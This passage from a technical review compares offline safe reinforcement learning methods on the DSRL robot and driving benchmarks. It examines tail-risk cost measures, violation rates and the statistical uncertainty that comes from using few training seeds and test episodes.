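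At run time, FOCAL generates a set of candidate actions (16 in the tests of this procedure), discards those that its learned critic predicts are hazardous, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, it takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard. A hazardous action can still pass this final filter if the critic's prediction is wrong. FOCAL took 1.43 seconds to complete a thousand steps of one running task, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

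### BCRL's scores and their sensitivity

Brahmanage and Kumar used DSRL's own limits and all 38 tasks. The table again gives reward, then cost.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium (κ = 20, 40, 80) | Bullet-Safety-Gym (κ = 10, 20, 40) | MetaDrive (κ = 10, 20, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |
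| LSPC | 0.34 / 1.10 | 0.60 / 1.01 | 0.74 / 1.24 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |

BCRL is claimed to be safe on all 38 tasks, and the published results support this by the benchmark's definition, an average cost of at most 1. CAPS, the next best by this measure, was safe on 34. CCAC showed the same pattern as CPQ in the 2023 comparison. It had a cost of 11.31 on CarButton1 and was idle in all nine driving tasks.

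The paper's other main claim, that BCRL has the highest average performance in all three simulators, holds only among methods with an average cost of at most 1. CDT and LSPC each earned more reward than BCRL in two simulators. Among the methods that meet the cost threshold, BCRL's lead is 0.02 over CAPS in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.01 in Bullet-Safety-Gym, both too small to mean much with three training runs per limit. Its lead over CDT in MetaDrive is much larger, at 0.27.

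Part of that lead depends on which version of BCRL is used. The table uses the budget rule for random environments in the first two simulators and plain subtraction in MetaDrive, which Brahmanage and Kumar describe as deterministic. With the rule for random environments, BCRL's reward in MetaDrive drops from 0.69 to 0.48, which is still the highest in the table among methods within the limit, but only by 0.06.

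Brahmanage and Kumar's test of the cost critic shows how little room there is between exceeding the cost limit and freezing. A setting called the *expectile* determines how closely V_C follows the lowest-cost action recorded in a state, and lowering it produces lower cost estimates. They trained BCRL with three expectile settings on eight tasks, six of which appear here.

| Task | Expectile 0.2 | Expectile 0.3 | Expectile 0.4 |
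|---|---|---|---|
| HopperVelocity | 0.39 / 1.19 | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.43 / 0.21 |
| SwimmerVelocity | 0.30 / 2.19 | 0.49 / 0.98 | 0.57 / 1.19 |
| PointPush2 | 0.15 / 1.07 | 0.14 / 0.71 | 0.12 / 0.58 |
| CarRun | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.90 / 0.21 |
| DroneRun | 0.58 / 0.54 | 0.16 / 0.11 | −0.01 / 0.00 |
| BallRun | 0.20 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 3.09 | 0.01 / 3.79 |

DroneRun is the clearest case of an agent freezing. As the cost estimates rise, its reward falls from 0.58 to zero, and its cost also falls to zero. On HopperVelocity, a small change in the setting changes the verdict from unsafe to safe. On six of the eight tasks, cost falls steadily as the estimates rise, as the account of critic error predicts. Brahmanage and Kumar call a lower expectile more conservative, but on most of these tasks it produces the less cautious policy. On BallRun, cost rises with the estimates. Brahmanage and Kumar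 don't explain this, so the account is incomplete.

The main scores match the results in this test with a setting of 0.3 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 0.2 for the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. If the two settings were swapped, four of the eight tasks would exceed the limit. Raising a similar setting for the reward critic from 0.5 to 0.6 brought the cost to 3.30 on BallRun and 2.75 on DroneRun. BCRL's perfect record therefore holds for the settings its developers chose for each simulator, and a user without a simulator would have to find equally good settings some other way.

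In a different test, Brahmanage and Kumar stopped the cost critic's training after 20, 50 or 80 percent of its steps and found only slightly more violations. This is compatible with the larger effect of changing the expectile if the critic learns most of what it needs early on. Stopping early would then leave its estimates somewhat noisy, whereas changing the expectile moves a policy across a fixed limit because it shifts all the estimates in one direction.

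### FOCAL's scores at stricter limits

The FOCAL paper covers 26 tasks at stricter limits, so its costs can't go directly beside those above.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, 9 tasks (κ = 10) | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks (κ = 5) | MetaDrive, 9 tasks (κ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
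| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

According to the FOCAL paper, only FISOR and FOCAL consistently respect the limits among the methods compared, and its table supports this. The table gives weaker support for the paper's claim of "competitive or higher" returns. FOCAL's average reward in Safety-Gymnasium was 0.14 higher than FISOR's, but more than half of that difference comes from a single task, HopperVelocity, where FOCAL scored 0.83 and FISOR 0.14. FOCAL's 0.15 advantage in Bullet-Safety-Gym is broader, with higher rewards on seven of the eight tasks. In MetaDrive, FISOR had about the same average reward as FOCAL and roughly a third of the safety cost, so it is the better method there when both averages are considered.

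FOCAL had a safety cost of 0.00 on ten tasks, but on some of them it gave up a lot of reward to achieve this. In SwimmerVelocity its reward was 0.13, while LSPC earned 0.62 and stayed within the cost limit. FOCAL may still suit someone whose main aim is to avoid all violations.

### The reward given up for compliance

CDT and BCRL were evaluated on the same test, so their scores give a rough estimate of how much reward is lost by complying with safety constraints. In Safety-Gymnasium, BCRL's reward was 0.16 lower than CDT's and its average cost was 0.49 lower. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, its reward was 0.10 lower and its average cost was 0.37 lower. In MetaDrive, BCRL earned 0.27 more reward at practically the same cost, so CDT could have earned more there without a meaningful increase in cost.

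The Safety-Gymnasium average conceals large differences between types of task. These are the averages within each type, as reward and cost:

| Type of task | BC-Safe | CDT | BCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button (4 tasks) | 0.07 / 0.78 | 0.33 / 1.61 | −0.02 / 0.55 |
| Goal (4) | 0.28 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 1.23 | 0.39 / 0.59 |
| Push (4) | 0.11 / 0.50 | 0.24 / 0.71 | 0.13 / 0.49 |
| Circle (4) | 0.45 / 1.48 | 0.62 / 1.50 | 0.53 / 0.63 |
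| Velocity (5) | 0.70 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.41 | 0.77 / 0.58 |

The four Button tasks account for over 40 percent of the reward gap between BCRL and CDT, and the Goal tasks account for another quarter. The gap is close to zero in the Velocity tasks, as expected, because speed and safety hardly conflict there.

In Push, CDT earned nearly twice as much reward as BCRL, and both kept their average cost within the limit, so the limit didn't require BCRL's reward to be that low. BCRL used only about half of the allowed cost on Push and 57 percent over all 21 tasks. This may be partly because the budget rule can exclude acceptable policies and partly because of the choice of expectile.

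BCRL's average reward is only 0.04 higher than BC-Safe's in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.06 higher in Bullet-Safety-Gym, even though BC-Safe only copies safe episodes and has no cost critic or budget. BCRL's clearest improvement on the robot tasks is in Circle, where it got more reward than BC-Safe and brought the cost from well above the limit to well below it. It also stays within the cost limit on the seven tasks where BC-Safe fails to, and handles new limits without retraining. In MetaDrive, BCRL's reward is 0.69 and BC-Safe's is 0.18, a gap too large to be explained by any choice of version or setting in the published tests.

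### The Button tasks

A normalized reward of 0 matches the lowest return in the recorded data. Across DSRL's seven methods and the four newer ones in Brahmanage and Kumar's comparison (counting both versions of BCRL), the best reward from a policy within the cost limit is 0.16 on PointButton1, 0.14 on PointButton2, 0.07 on CarButton1 and −0.01 on CarButton2. The FOCAL paper includes only the two CarButton tasks, where FISOR and FOCAL scored between −0.02 and 0.01 at the stricter limit of 10. All of these results count as safe, although the robots barely performed the tasks.

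It would be natural to conclude that nobody can press buttons safely under these limits, but the published scores contradict this for at least one task. On PointButton1, CDT has a reward of 0.53 at a cost of 1.68, and BC-Safe has 0.06 at 0.52. An operator who drew lots before each episode, using CDT 41 percent of the time and BC-Safe otherwise, would get

$$0.41\cdot 0.53+0.59\cdot 0.06\approx 0.25,\qquad 0.41\cdot 1.68+0.59\cdot 0.52\approx 1.00$$

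This mixture of two methods from 2023 barely meets the benchmark's criterion and gets more than three times the reward of BCRL's main version, which scored 0.07. Its drawbacks are that the operator would need to know both costs in advance and that the policy breaks the limit in two episodes out of five. But it shows that the near-zero rewards on PointButton1 come from the methods rather than the limits.

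The same approach scores only 0.10 on CarButton1 and 0.04 on CarButton2. Either the car can't earn much reward within these limits, or no current method has learned how from the data. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### Which rankings hold across papers

The two methods that never exceed the limit are FOCAL and Brahmanage and Kumar's, but neither paper's main comparison includes both. An indirect comparison is possible because FOCAL and FISOR don't use κ, so DSRL's limits would change only the number their costs are divided by, not their behavior. Dividing their published costs by 3.43, the ratio between the two sets of limits, puts them on DSRL's scale. For Safety-Gymnasium, the other methods' averages below cover only the nine tasks in the FOCAL paper.

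| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, 9 tasks | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.61 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCRL | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| FISOR (converted) | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.07 |
| FOCAL (converted) | 0.47 / 0.11 | 0.54 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.20 |

By this calculation, FOCAL matches BCRL's reward on the nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with less than a quarter of the cost. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, its reward is 0.04 lower than BCRL's, and its cost is less than a tenth as high. In MetaDrive, BCRL earns almost twice the reward but incurs four times the cost, so the choice there depends on how much a violation matters. Different groups trained these policies with different code, so only a direct test could settle which method ranks higher.

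Some older results hold in both sets of tests. BCQ-Lag, COptiDICE and plain imitation of all the data have average costs far above the limit in every simulator. CPQ is idle in MetaDrive, with an average reward of −0.06 in both sets. LSPC exceeds the limit on average in Safety-Gymnasium and MetaDrive.

Other verdicts depend on the limit or on who ran the tests. In MetaDrive, CDT is safe on average under DSRL's limits, with a cost of 0.80, but unsafe at κ = 5, with a cost of 1.45. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, LSPC slightly exceeds its limit in Brahmanage and Kumar's table, with a cost of 1.01, but stays well within a much stricter limit in the FOCAL paper, with a cost of 0.32. Its reward is also lower in the FOCAL paper, 0.43 against 0.60, so the LSPC policies tested there were probably more cautious.

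## Average cost and the worst episodes

DSRL's cost score is the average of the total cost in each episode. It doesn't show how much the totals vary between episodes, or whether the unsafe steps within an episode came in one long stretch or at scattered moments. Where the cost is a 0/1 flag, the score also doesn't show how bad each unsafe step was. For example, a car that brushes a barrier and a car that hits it at full speed both get a 1.

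### The average of the worst tenth

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost return of the worst share α of episodes. If F⁻¹(u) is the cost return that a share u of episodes does not exceed, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

The measure is the average cost over the worst fraction α of test episodes. At α = 1, it is the ordinary mean. At α = 0.1, with 100 test episodes, it is the average over the ten episodes with the highest cost.

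The mixture of a careful and a reckless policy from the trade-off discussion has a cost return of 0 in 60 percent of episodes and 50 in the other 40 percent. Its mean cost return is 20, which exactly meets a limit of 20. The worst tenth of its episodes are all reckless, so its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 50, two and a half times the limit. The worst half contains four reckless episodes for every careful one, so its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 40.

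*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) instead defines CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the cutoff F⁻¹(1 − α). For the mixture at α = 0.5, that cutoff is 0, so the average includes every episode and is 20 instead of 40. The two definitions agree when the cost distribution is continuous, but they can differ in these simulators, where cost returns are usually whole numbers and many are zero.

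Two policies can take the same actions equally often and still have cost distributions with different tails. Suppose an episode offers 50 chances to cut a corner, each of which costs 1 and has no effect on the others. The mixture takes all 50 chances with probability 0.4 and otherwise takes none, so its mean cost is 20. Another policy takes each chance independently with probability 0.4. Its mean is also 20, but its totals stay close to that mean, and its worst tenth of episodes averages about 26. The two policies are equivalent in the linear programs of CMDP theory because they have the same occupancy measure.

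The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at least the mean over all episodes. It is at most ten times that mean, because costs are never negative and the worst tenth can't account for more than the total. A policy with a normalized cost of 0.1 or less at a given limit therefore keeps the average of its worst tenth within that limit, at least over the test episodes. At a normalized cost of 0.9, the worst tenth could average anywhere from 0.9 to 9 times the limit.

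### Violation rate and violation magnitude

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, define two further measures. The *violation rate* is the share of episodes whose cost return exceeds the limit. The *violation magnitude* is the average excess over the limit among those episodes:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{N_{\text{viol}}}{N},\qquad \text{magnitude}=\frac{1}{N_{\text{viol}}}\sum_{i:\,C_i>\kappa}(C_i-\kappa)$$

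They apply these formulas mainly to training episodes, but the formulas work equally well for a finished policy's test episodes. The invented policies below all have a mean cost of 20 and a cost limit of 20, so DSRL would give each a normalized cost of 1.00.

| Cost returns | Violation rate | Violation magnitude | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in every episode | 0% | none | 20 |
| 50 in 40% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 40% | 30 | 50 |
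| 200 in 10% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 10% | 180 | 200 |
| 1,000 in 2% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 2% | 980 | 200 |

The violation rate alone makes the last policy look better than the two above it, although its robot is unsafe at all 1,000 steps in one episode out of fifty. CVaR doesn't distinguish the last two policies because it is an average over the worst tenth of episodes. A reader needs at least the violation rate and the magnitude together. Magnitude here means how far an episode's total cost exceeds the limit, not the force of any single collision.

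Real policies can rank differently by mean cost and by the share of episodes that exceed the cost limit. Zhang and colleagues tested four finished policies on a swimming robot with a cost limit of 25. All four had mean costs below the limit, between 16.8 and 22.4, but each exceeded it in some episodes. The policy with a mean of 21.3 exceeded the limit in 38 percent of episodes, compared with 28 percent for the policy with a mean of 22.4.

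### Tails in the navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured cost in the worst tenth of episodes for five established safe-learning algorithms. Three (TRPO-Lag, SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag) attach a Lagrange multiplier to a general-purpose learning algorithm. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the cost limit into each update of the policy. The tasks were PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and PointButton1 from Safety-Gymnasium, with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25. They ran each finished policy for 100 episodes, each with a new floor layout, and called the policy *tail-safe* if its ten costliest episodes averaged at most 25.

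The policies acted deterministically during the test, so most of the variation between episodes probably comes from the layouts. The results are averages over one to four training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Reward return | Mean cost | Mean cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lag | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lag | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
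| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lag | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lag | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lag | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lag | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

No entry is tail-safe, since the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Only CPO on PointGoal1 fits the paper's title, because its mean cost of 19 is within the limit while its worst tenth averages 139. The other eight entries exceed the limit on average too, so an ordinary DSRL-style table would already mark them as unsafe.

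A second experiment added OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's adaptation of a recent method. Its cost critic predicts 16 points of the distribution of future cost instead of a single average, and the policy's penalty is based on the four highest. While collecting data, OQ-SAC also shifts its actions toward those that might turn out better than estimated. Tetteh and Fleming compared it with SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag on four running tasks, which have a speed limit, and four navigation tasks. Each cell gives the reward return, the mean cost and the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

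| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 |
| Hopper | 877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 70 / 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 |

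Tetteh and Fleming don't count the cases that pass on the mean and fail in the tail, but their tables list mean and tail costs for 32 different pairs of algorithm and task across the two experiments. Averaged over training runs, eleven pairs have a mean cost within the limit. Eight of those are on running tasks, and their average tail costs are also within the limit, though a few individual runs exceed it. The other three are on navigation tasks, and all three fail in the tail: CPO on PointGoal1, and OQ-SAC and SAC-Lag on PointPush1.

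All three have rewards close to zero, so the study has no navigation policy that does its job well, passes on average and fails in its worst episodes. The robots that reached many goals failed both tests, and only robots that reached hardly any passed on average. An idle robot can still have a high-cost episode, perhaps because it drifts into a hazard and stays there, incurring a cost of 1 at every step. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's tail cost of 204 implies a mean of at least 20.4. The reported mean is 20 after rounding, so nearly all of its cost must have come from about one episode in ten.

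### Where the tail came under control

Tetteh and Fleming also asked whether stricter training could bring the tail within the limit without giving up reward. They tried four approaches on the navigation tasks:

- *Feasibility gating* maximizes reward in states that a critic judges safe and minimizes the worst future violation everywhere else, much as FISOR does offline.
- *Budget as state* lets the agent observe how much of its allowance remains. Once the allowance is gone, a penalty replaces the reward.
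- A *tail-driven multiplier* raises the fine in response to bad recent episodes instead of the average. One version uses the worst tenth of the last ten episodes, which is simply the worst of the ten.
- A *quantile cost critic* predicts 32 points of the cost distribution for each action and penalizes the highest ones.

None of the approaches controlled the cost of the worst episodes. Across 17 PointGoal1 results, including one from an unconstrained agent, heavier penalties pushed the reward toward zero, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. The same happened on PointButton1, where two of the approaches left that cost between 200 and 420. Each configuration was trained only once, but very different methods failed in the same way. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the task requires the robot to go, so a penalty can't remove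 the dangerous behavior without also removing the useful behavior.

The running tasks were far easier. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalized only the mean cost was also tail-safe in every run, as was a version without the shifted actions. SAC-Lag became tail-safe on both tasks when the researchers trained it with a stricter limit than the one used in the test, but they tried only one run per setting. With a training limit of 10, its reward on HalfCheetah was 1,693, about 40 percent less than OQ-SAC's.

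Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the cost of the worst episodes can be controlled when a policy reliably produces episodes that are both safe and well rewarded. OQ-SAC stayed within the cost limit in all 200 HalfCheetah episodes, with a median reward of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7 percent of episodes had low cost and high reward.

This explanation is partly true by arithmetic. If ten or more of 100 episodes exceed 25, the ten worst must average more than 25, so a tail-safe policy must keep at least 91 episodes within the limit. The explanation is therefore more useful for describing success than for predicting it on a new task. In addition, all the successes came from running tasks and all the failures from navigation tasks, which differ in many other ways.

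A test on PointGoal1 varied the number of hazards to separate these factors, but it used only one training run per setting, and none produced a safe agent. With one, four and eight hazards, the robot's reward stayed near 27 while its tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern. The robot earned no reward and stayed within the cost limit in 94 of 100 episodes, but its ten worst episodes had an average cost of 116. The six episodes over the limit must have averaged at least 177.

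### What carries over to offline agents

The agents in this study learned online. Most took a million steps in the simulator, and OQ-SAC began with 10,000 random steps, so the study's results don't measure how an agent trained on a fixed dataset would behave. The method of measurement still applies to offline agents because it needs only the cost of each test episode, and so does the arithmetic relating the tail to the mean. The tasks are also relevant, because DSRL includes the same navigation and running tasks with the same random layouts.

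The tails of the cost distribution may differ in size between offline and online agents. Distribution shift is an additional cause of terrible episodes for offline agents, since one mistake can lead to many more. That would concentrate cost in a few episodes. On the other hand, DSRL's data for the Goal tasks already contain episodes with high reward and low cost, which an online agent has to discover for itself. Some of these episodes scored well because their layouts were easy.

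Published averages can show that the worst tenth of a policy's episodes is within the cost limit only when the policy has almost no cost. FOCAL's normalized cost is 0.00 on ten of its 26 tasks, so its worst tenth must average within the limit on those tasks. On the other 16, its normalized cost is between 0.31 and 0.94, so the worst tenth could average as much as three to nine times the limit, depending on the task.

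### Ten violations in a row

CVaR is still computed from each episode's total cost, so it doesn't reflect the order of events. For example, two drives of 1,000 steps can both have a cost return of 10. In one, the car touches the edge of the forbidden zone ten times and steers out after one step each time. In the other, it enters once and stays for ten steps. Every measure described so far gives these drives the same score.

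Eckel and colleagues propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which starts from the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode. That run is 1 step in the scattered drive and 10 in the other. Dividing by episode length gives 0.001 and 0.010. They then take the highest value in each batch of training episodes and average these values over the batches.

EMCC is meant to measure how dangerously an agent explores while it learns, so it is computed separately for each third of training. The published results average only the worst tenth of batches. On the hardest level of a small navigation task built for the study, CPO and a method called WCSAC were both unsafe in 11 percent of all training steps. In the last third of training, however, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50, meaning WCSAC's longest runs of unsafe steps lasted about half an episode.

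An offline agent doesn't explore, but researchers could still report the longest run in each test episode of the finished policy. This would be especially informative for offline agents, because an agent lost in unfamiliar states would tend to produce long runs. However, a short run doesn't prove that a policy is safe. In the same task, TRPO-Lag ended training with the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms because it took a short route straight through the forbidden area. Its cost was 9 in almost every test episode, against a limit of 5.

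Dividing total cost by episode length can also produce odd results when episodes end early. In MetaDrive, a car that leaves the road at step 20 would score 1/20, or 0.05, while a car that scrapes along another car for 12 steps of a 1,000-step drive would score 0.012.

Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation does more harm than a few occasional ones. This is plausible for an overheating motor or a robot standing in a danger zone. For collisions the opposite can be true, since ten separate steps of contact may be ten crashes, while ten consecutive steps may be only one. Reporting both the number of separate violations and the length of the longest would cover both cases, but someone still has to decide which kind of harm the cost represents.

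### Expected budgets and per-state safety

FISOR and FOCAL aim for something stricter than a good average or a good tail. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, a function h(s) is positive when state s violates the constraint. A state is feasible if some policy can avoid every violation from there on:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{t}\ h(s_t)\le 0$$

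A policy that starts in a feasible state fails this standard at its first unsafe step. The researchers still score FOCAL by its mean cost so that they can compare it with earlier methods. They acknowledge that their results show safety under the benchmark's protocol "rather than state-wise constraint satisfaction".

On some tasks, such as mediummean in MetaDrive, the benchmark counts FOCAL as safe despite repeated violations. Where FOCAL's cost does reach zero, the benchmark rates it no safer than an agent at the limit, but still counts the reward it gave up to get there. A fairer test would report the share of episodes without any violation. The mean cost can stand in for that share only when it is close to zero. With a limit of 10, a cost score of 0.00 means at most three unsafe steps across all 60 test episodes, if each costs 1.

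Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, recommend limiting an episode's total cost for things like energy consumption, but call a constraint at every step "indispensable in accident and damage avoidance". They consider an episode limit close to zero a poor substitute, because almost any policy will exceed it over thousands of steps and the total gives little indication of which action was responsible. The agent then often stops improving or ends up above the limit anyway.

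Checking only the cost of the current step doesn't work well either, because a car that is going too fast may be unable to avoid a crash by the time the cost appears. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the expected future cost at every state the agent visits, with later costs discounted:

$$Q_c(s_t,a_t)\le\delta\quad\text{for all } t$$

They set δ to 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, this rules out any action that is certain to cause a violation within about 229 steps. But Q_c is an expectation, so an action with a 5 percent chance of an immediate collision and no risk afterward has a value of 0.05 and is allowed. A constraint that applies to every state can therefore still permit occasional accidents.

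A limit on expected cost is the right standard for some kinds of harm. Tire wear, battery use and scraped paint add up, and 1,000 trips at a mean cost of 20 produce a total cost of 20,000 however it is distributed across trips. Expected cost is also easier to analyze mathematically. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their online method keeps expected cost within the limit throughout training, with high probability and under assumptions about how the system behaves. The method samples many plausible models of the system and requires the policy to meet the limit in each. The guarantee still allows single episodes to exceed the limit.

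A budget for expected cost is still not a good standard for collisions with people, where one episode with 200 unsafe steps may be far worse than ten with 20 each. DSRL's researchers already record the cost of every test episode, so they could publish the violation rate and the worst-tenth average without running anything new. The mean would still be steadier than the worst-tenth average because it uses every episode, while the worst tenth includes only two episodes when each policy is tested on 20.

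## Sampling error from few seeds and episodes

A mean cost measured over a few test episodes is an estimate, and a second test of the same algorithm would give a somewhat different number. Papers that use DSRL usually call a method safe or unsafe by comparing this estimate with the cost limit of 1, without working out how far off the estimate could be. With 20 episodes from each of three seeds, the likely error is often larger than the difference between the estimate and the limit.

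### Episodes, seeds and cost limits

A policy's cost varies between episodes because the floor layout, traffic or starting position changes. Cost also varies between training seeds because each seed produces a different policy. One policy may go around hazards while another clips their edges. Running more episodes averages out the variation between episodes, but estimating how often the algorithm produces a bad policy requires more training runs.

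Researchers choose the cost limits of 10, 20 and 40 rather than drawing them at random, so the difference between a method's scores at κ = 10 and κ = 40 isn't sampling error and doesn't belong in an error bar. It makes more sense to estimate the cost at each limit separately, which leaves 60 episodes from three policies per estimate.

Those 60 episodes are not 60 independent trials of the algorithm. Similarly, if doctors in a drug trial measured the blood pressure of three patients 20 times each, the 60 readings would describe those three patients well but give little evidence of how the drug works in other people.

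Whether to count episodes or training runs depends on the claim. An operator about to install one finished policy wants to know how that policy behaves, so its episodes are the right unit. A researcher who claims that an algorithm produces safe policies has to count training runs. Tetteh and Fleming make this kind of claim about an algorithm, but their results from a single run can't show how much outcomes vary between seeds.

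### A measured cost of 0.9

Suppose that a method's 60 test episodes at one limit include 42 with no cost and 18 with three times the permitted cost. The mean normalized cost is 0.9, so the method counts as safe. The standard deviation over the episodes is 1.4. If the episodes were independent, the standard error of the mean would be

$$\frac{1.4}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 0.18$$

and the 95% interval would be 0.9 ± 1.96 × 0.18, or about 0.55 to 1.25. The true mean could be well below the limit or a quarter above it, so the test hasn't decided whether the method is safe. With this standard error, a method whose true cost is 1.1 would still pass about 29 percent of the time, and one whose true cost is 0.9 would fail just as often. To narrow the interval to 0.8 to 1.0, the researchers would need about 750 independent episodes.

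Now suppose that 4 of the 18 costly episodes came from the first seed, 5 from the second and 9 from the third. The seeds' mean costs are then 0.60, 0.75 and 1.35. Treating each seed as one observation leaves three values, with a standard deviation of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.40/√3, or 0.23. Because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30 (from Student's t distribution). The interval becomes 0.9 ± 0.99, or 0 to 1.89, since cost can't be negative.

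The third policy is not necessarily worse than the others. Even if all three were equally good, chance alone would give their 20-episode averages a standard deviation of about 0.31. Three seeds are too few to tell real differences from luck.

### More episodes or more seeds

Let σ_seed be the standard deviation of true mean cost between policies, and σ_episode the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. With S seeds and n episodes each, the squared standard error is

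$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S\,n}$$

Raising n shrinks only the second term. With σ_seed = 0.4 and σ_episode = 1.4, the formula gives:

| Seeds | Episodes per seed | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 6 | 60 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 0.09 |

Ten seeds with six episodes each give a slightly better estimate than three seeds with a thousand episodes each. In the first row, the 60 episodes carry about as much information as 25 independent ones.

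These values of σ are invented, and for some algorithms the seeds may hardly differ. The maritime test by Brahmanage and Kumar suggests that both situations occur. They trained each method with three seeds and ran 100 episodes per seed, counting how often the ship reached its goal. CAPS had a success rate of 0.73 ± 0.16. If its three policies were equally good, chance would make their success rates differ by a standard deviation of only about 0.04. The published spread is nearly four times that, so the policies probably did differ. For BCRL, whose success rate was 0.88 ± 0.03, chance alone explains the whole spread. (This assumes that the ± is a standard deviation between seeds. It can't be one between episodes, which would be about 0.44 for CAPS.)

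The 95% interval for CAPS is 0.68 to 0.78 if the 300 episodes are treated as independent, but 0.33 to 1 if the three seeds are treated as the independent units.

### No violations in 60 episodes

A test without a single violation seems to settle the matter, and the usual formula agrees, since a standard deviation of 0 produces a standard error of 0. But a policy that violates the constraint in a share p of episodes still gets through n independent episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

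$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 60 episodes, the upper bound on the violation rate is 4.9 percent, so the policy could still violate the constraint on about one drive in twenty. For the 20 episodes of a single policy, the bound is 14 percent.

Supporting a claim that the violation rate is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 episodes without a violation. If one violation occurs, supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 episodes in total. Running this many episodes in a simulator is practical for a few finished policies, though even 2,995 is about 150 times as many as DSRL's protocol gives each policy.

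A short test can miss rare, large costs. The invented policy from the discussion of worst episodes has a cost of 1,000 in 2 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its mean cost is 20. In 30 percent of 60-episode tests, every episode would have zero cost, and a result table would list the policy's cost as 0.00 ± 0.00.

The same bound applies to seeds. If three training runs all produce policies without violations, up to 63 percent of the algorithm's policies could still be unsafe. Showing that at most one run in ten produces an unsafe policy takes 29 runs that all produce safe ones.

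### What the ± figures measure

Published spreads would help readers judge all this if they knew what each one measured. Brahmanage and Kumar's main results include these costs for PointButton1:

- CAPS: 0.58 ± 1.42
- BCRL: 0.79 ± 2.10
- CDT: 1.68 ± 0.13

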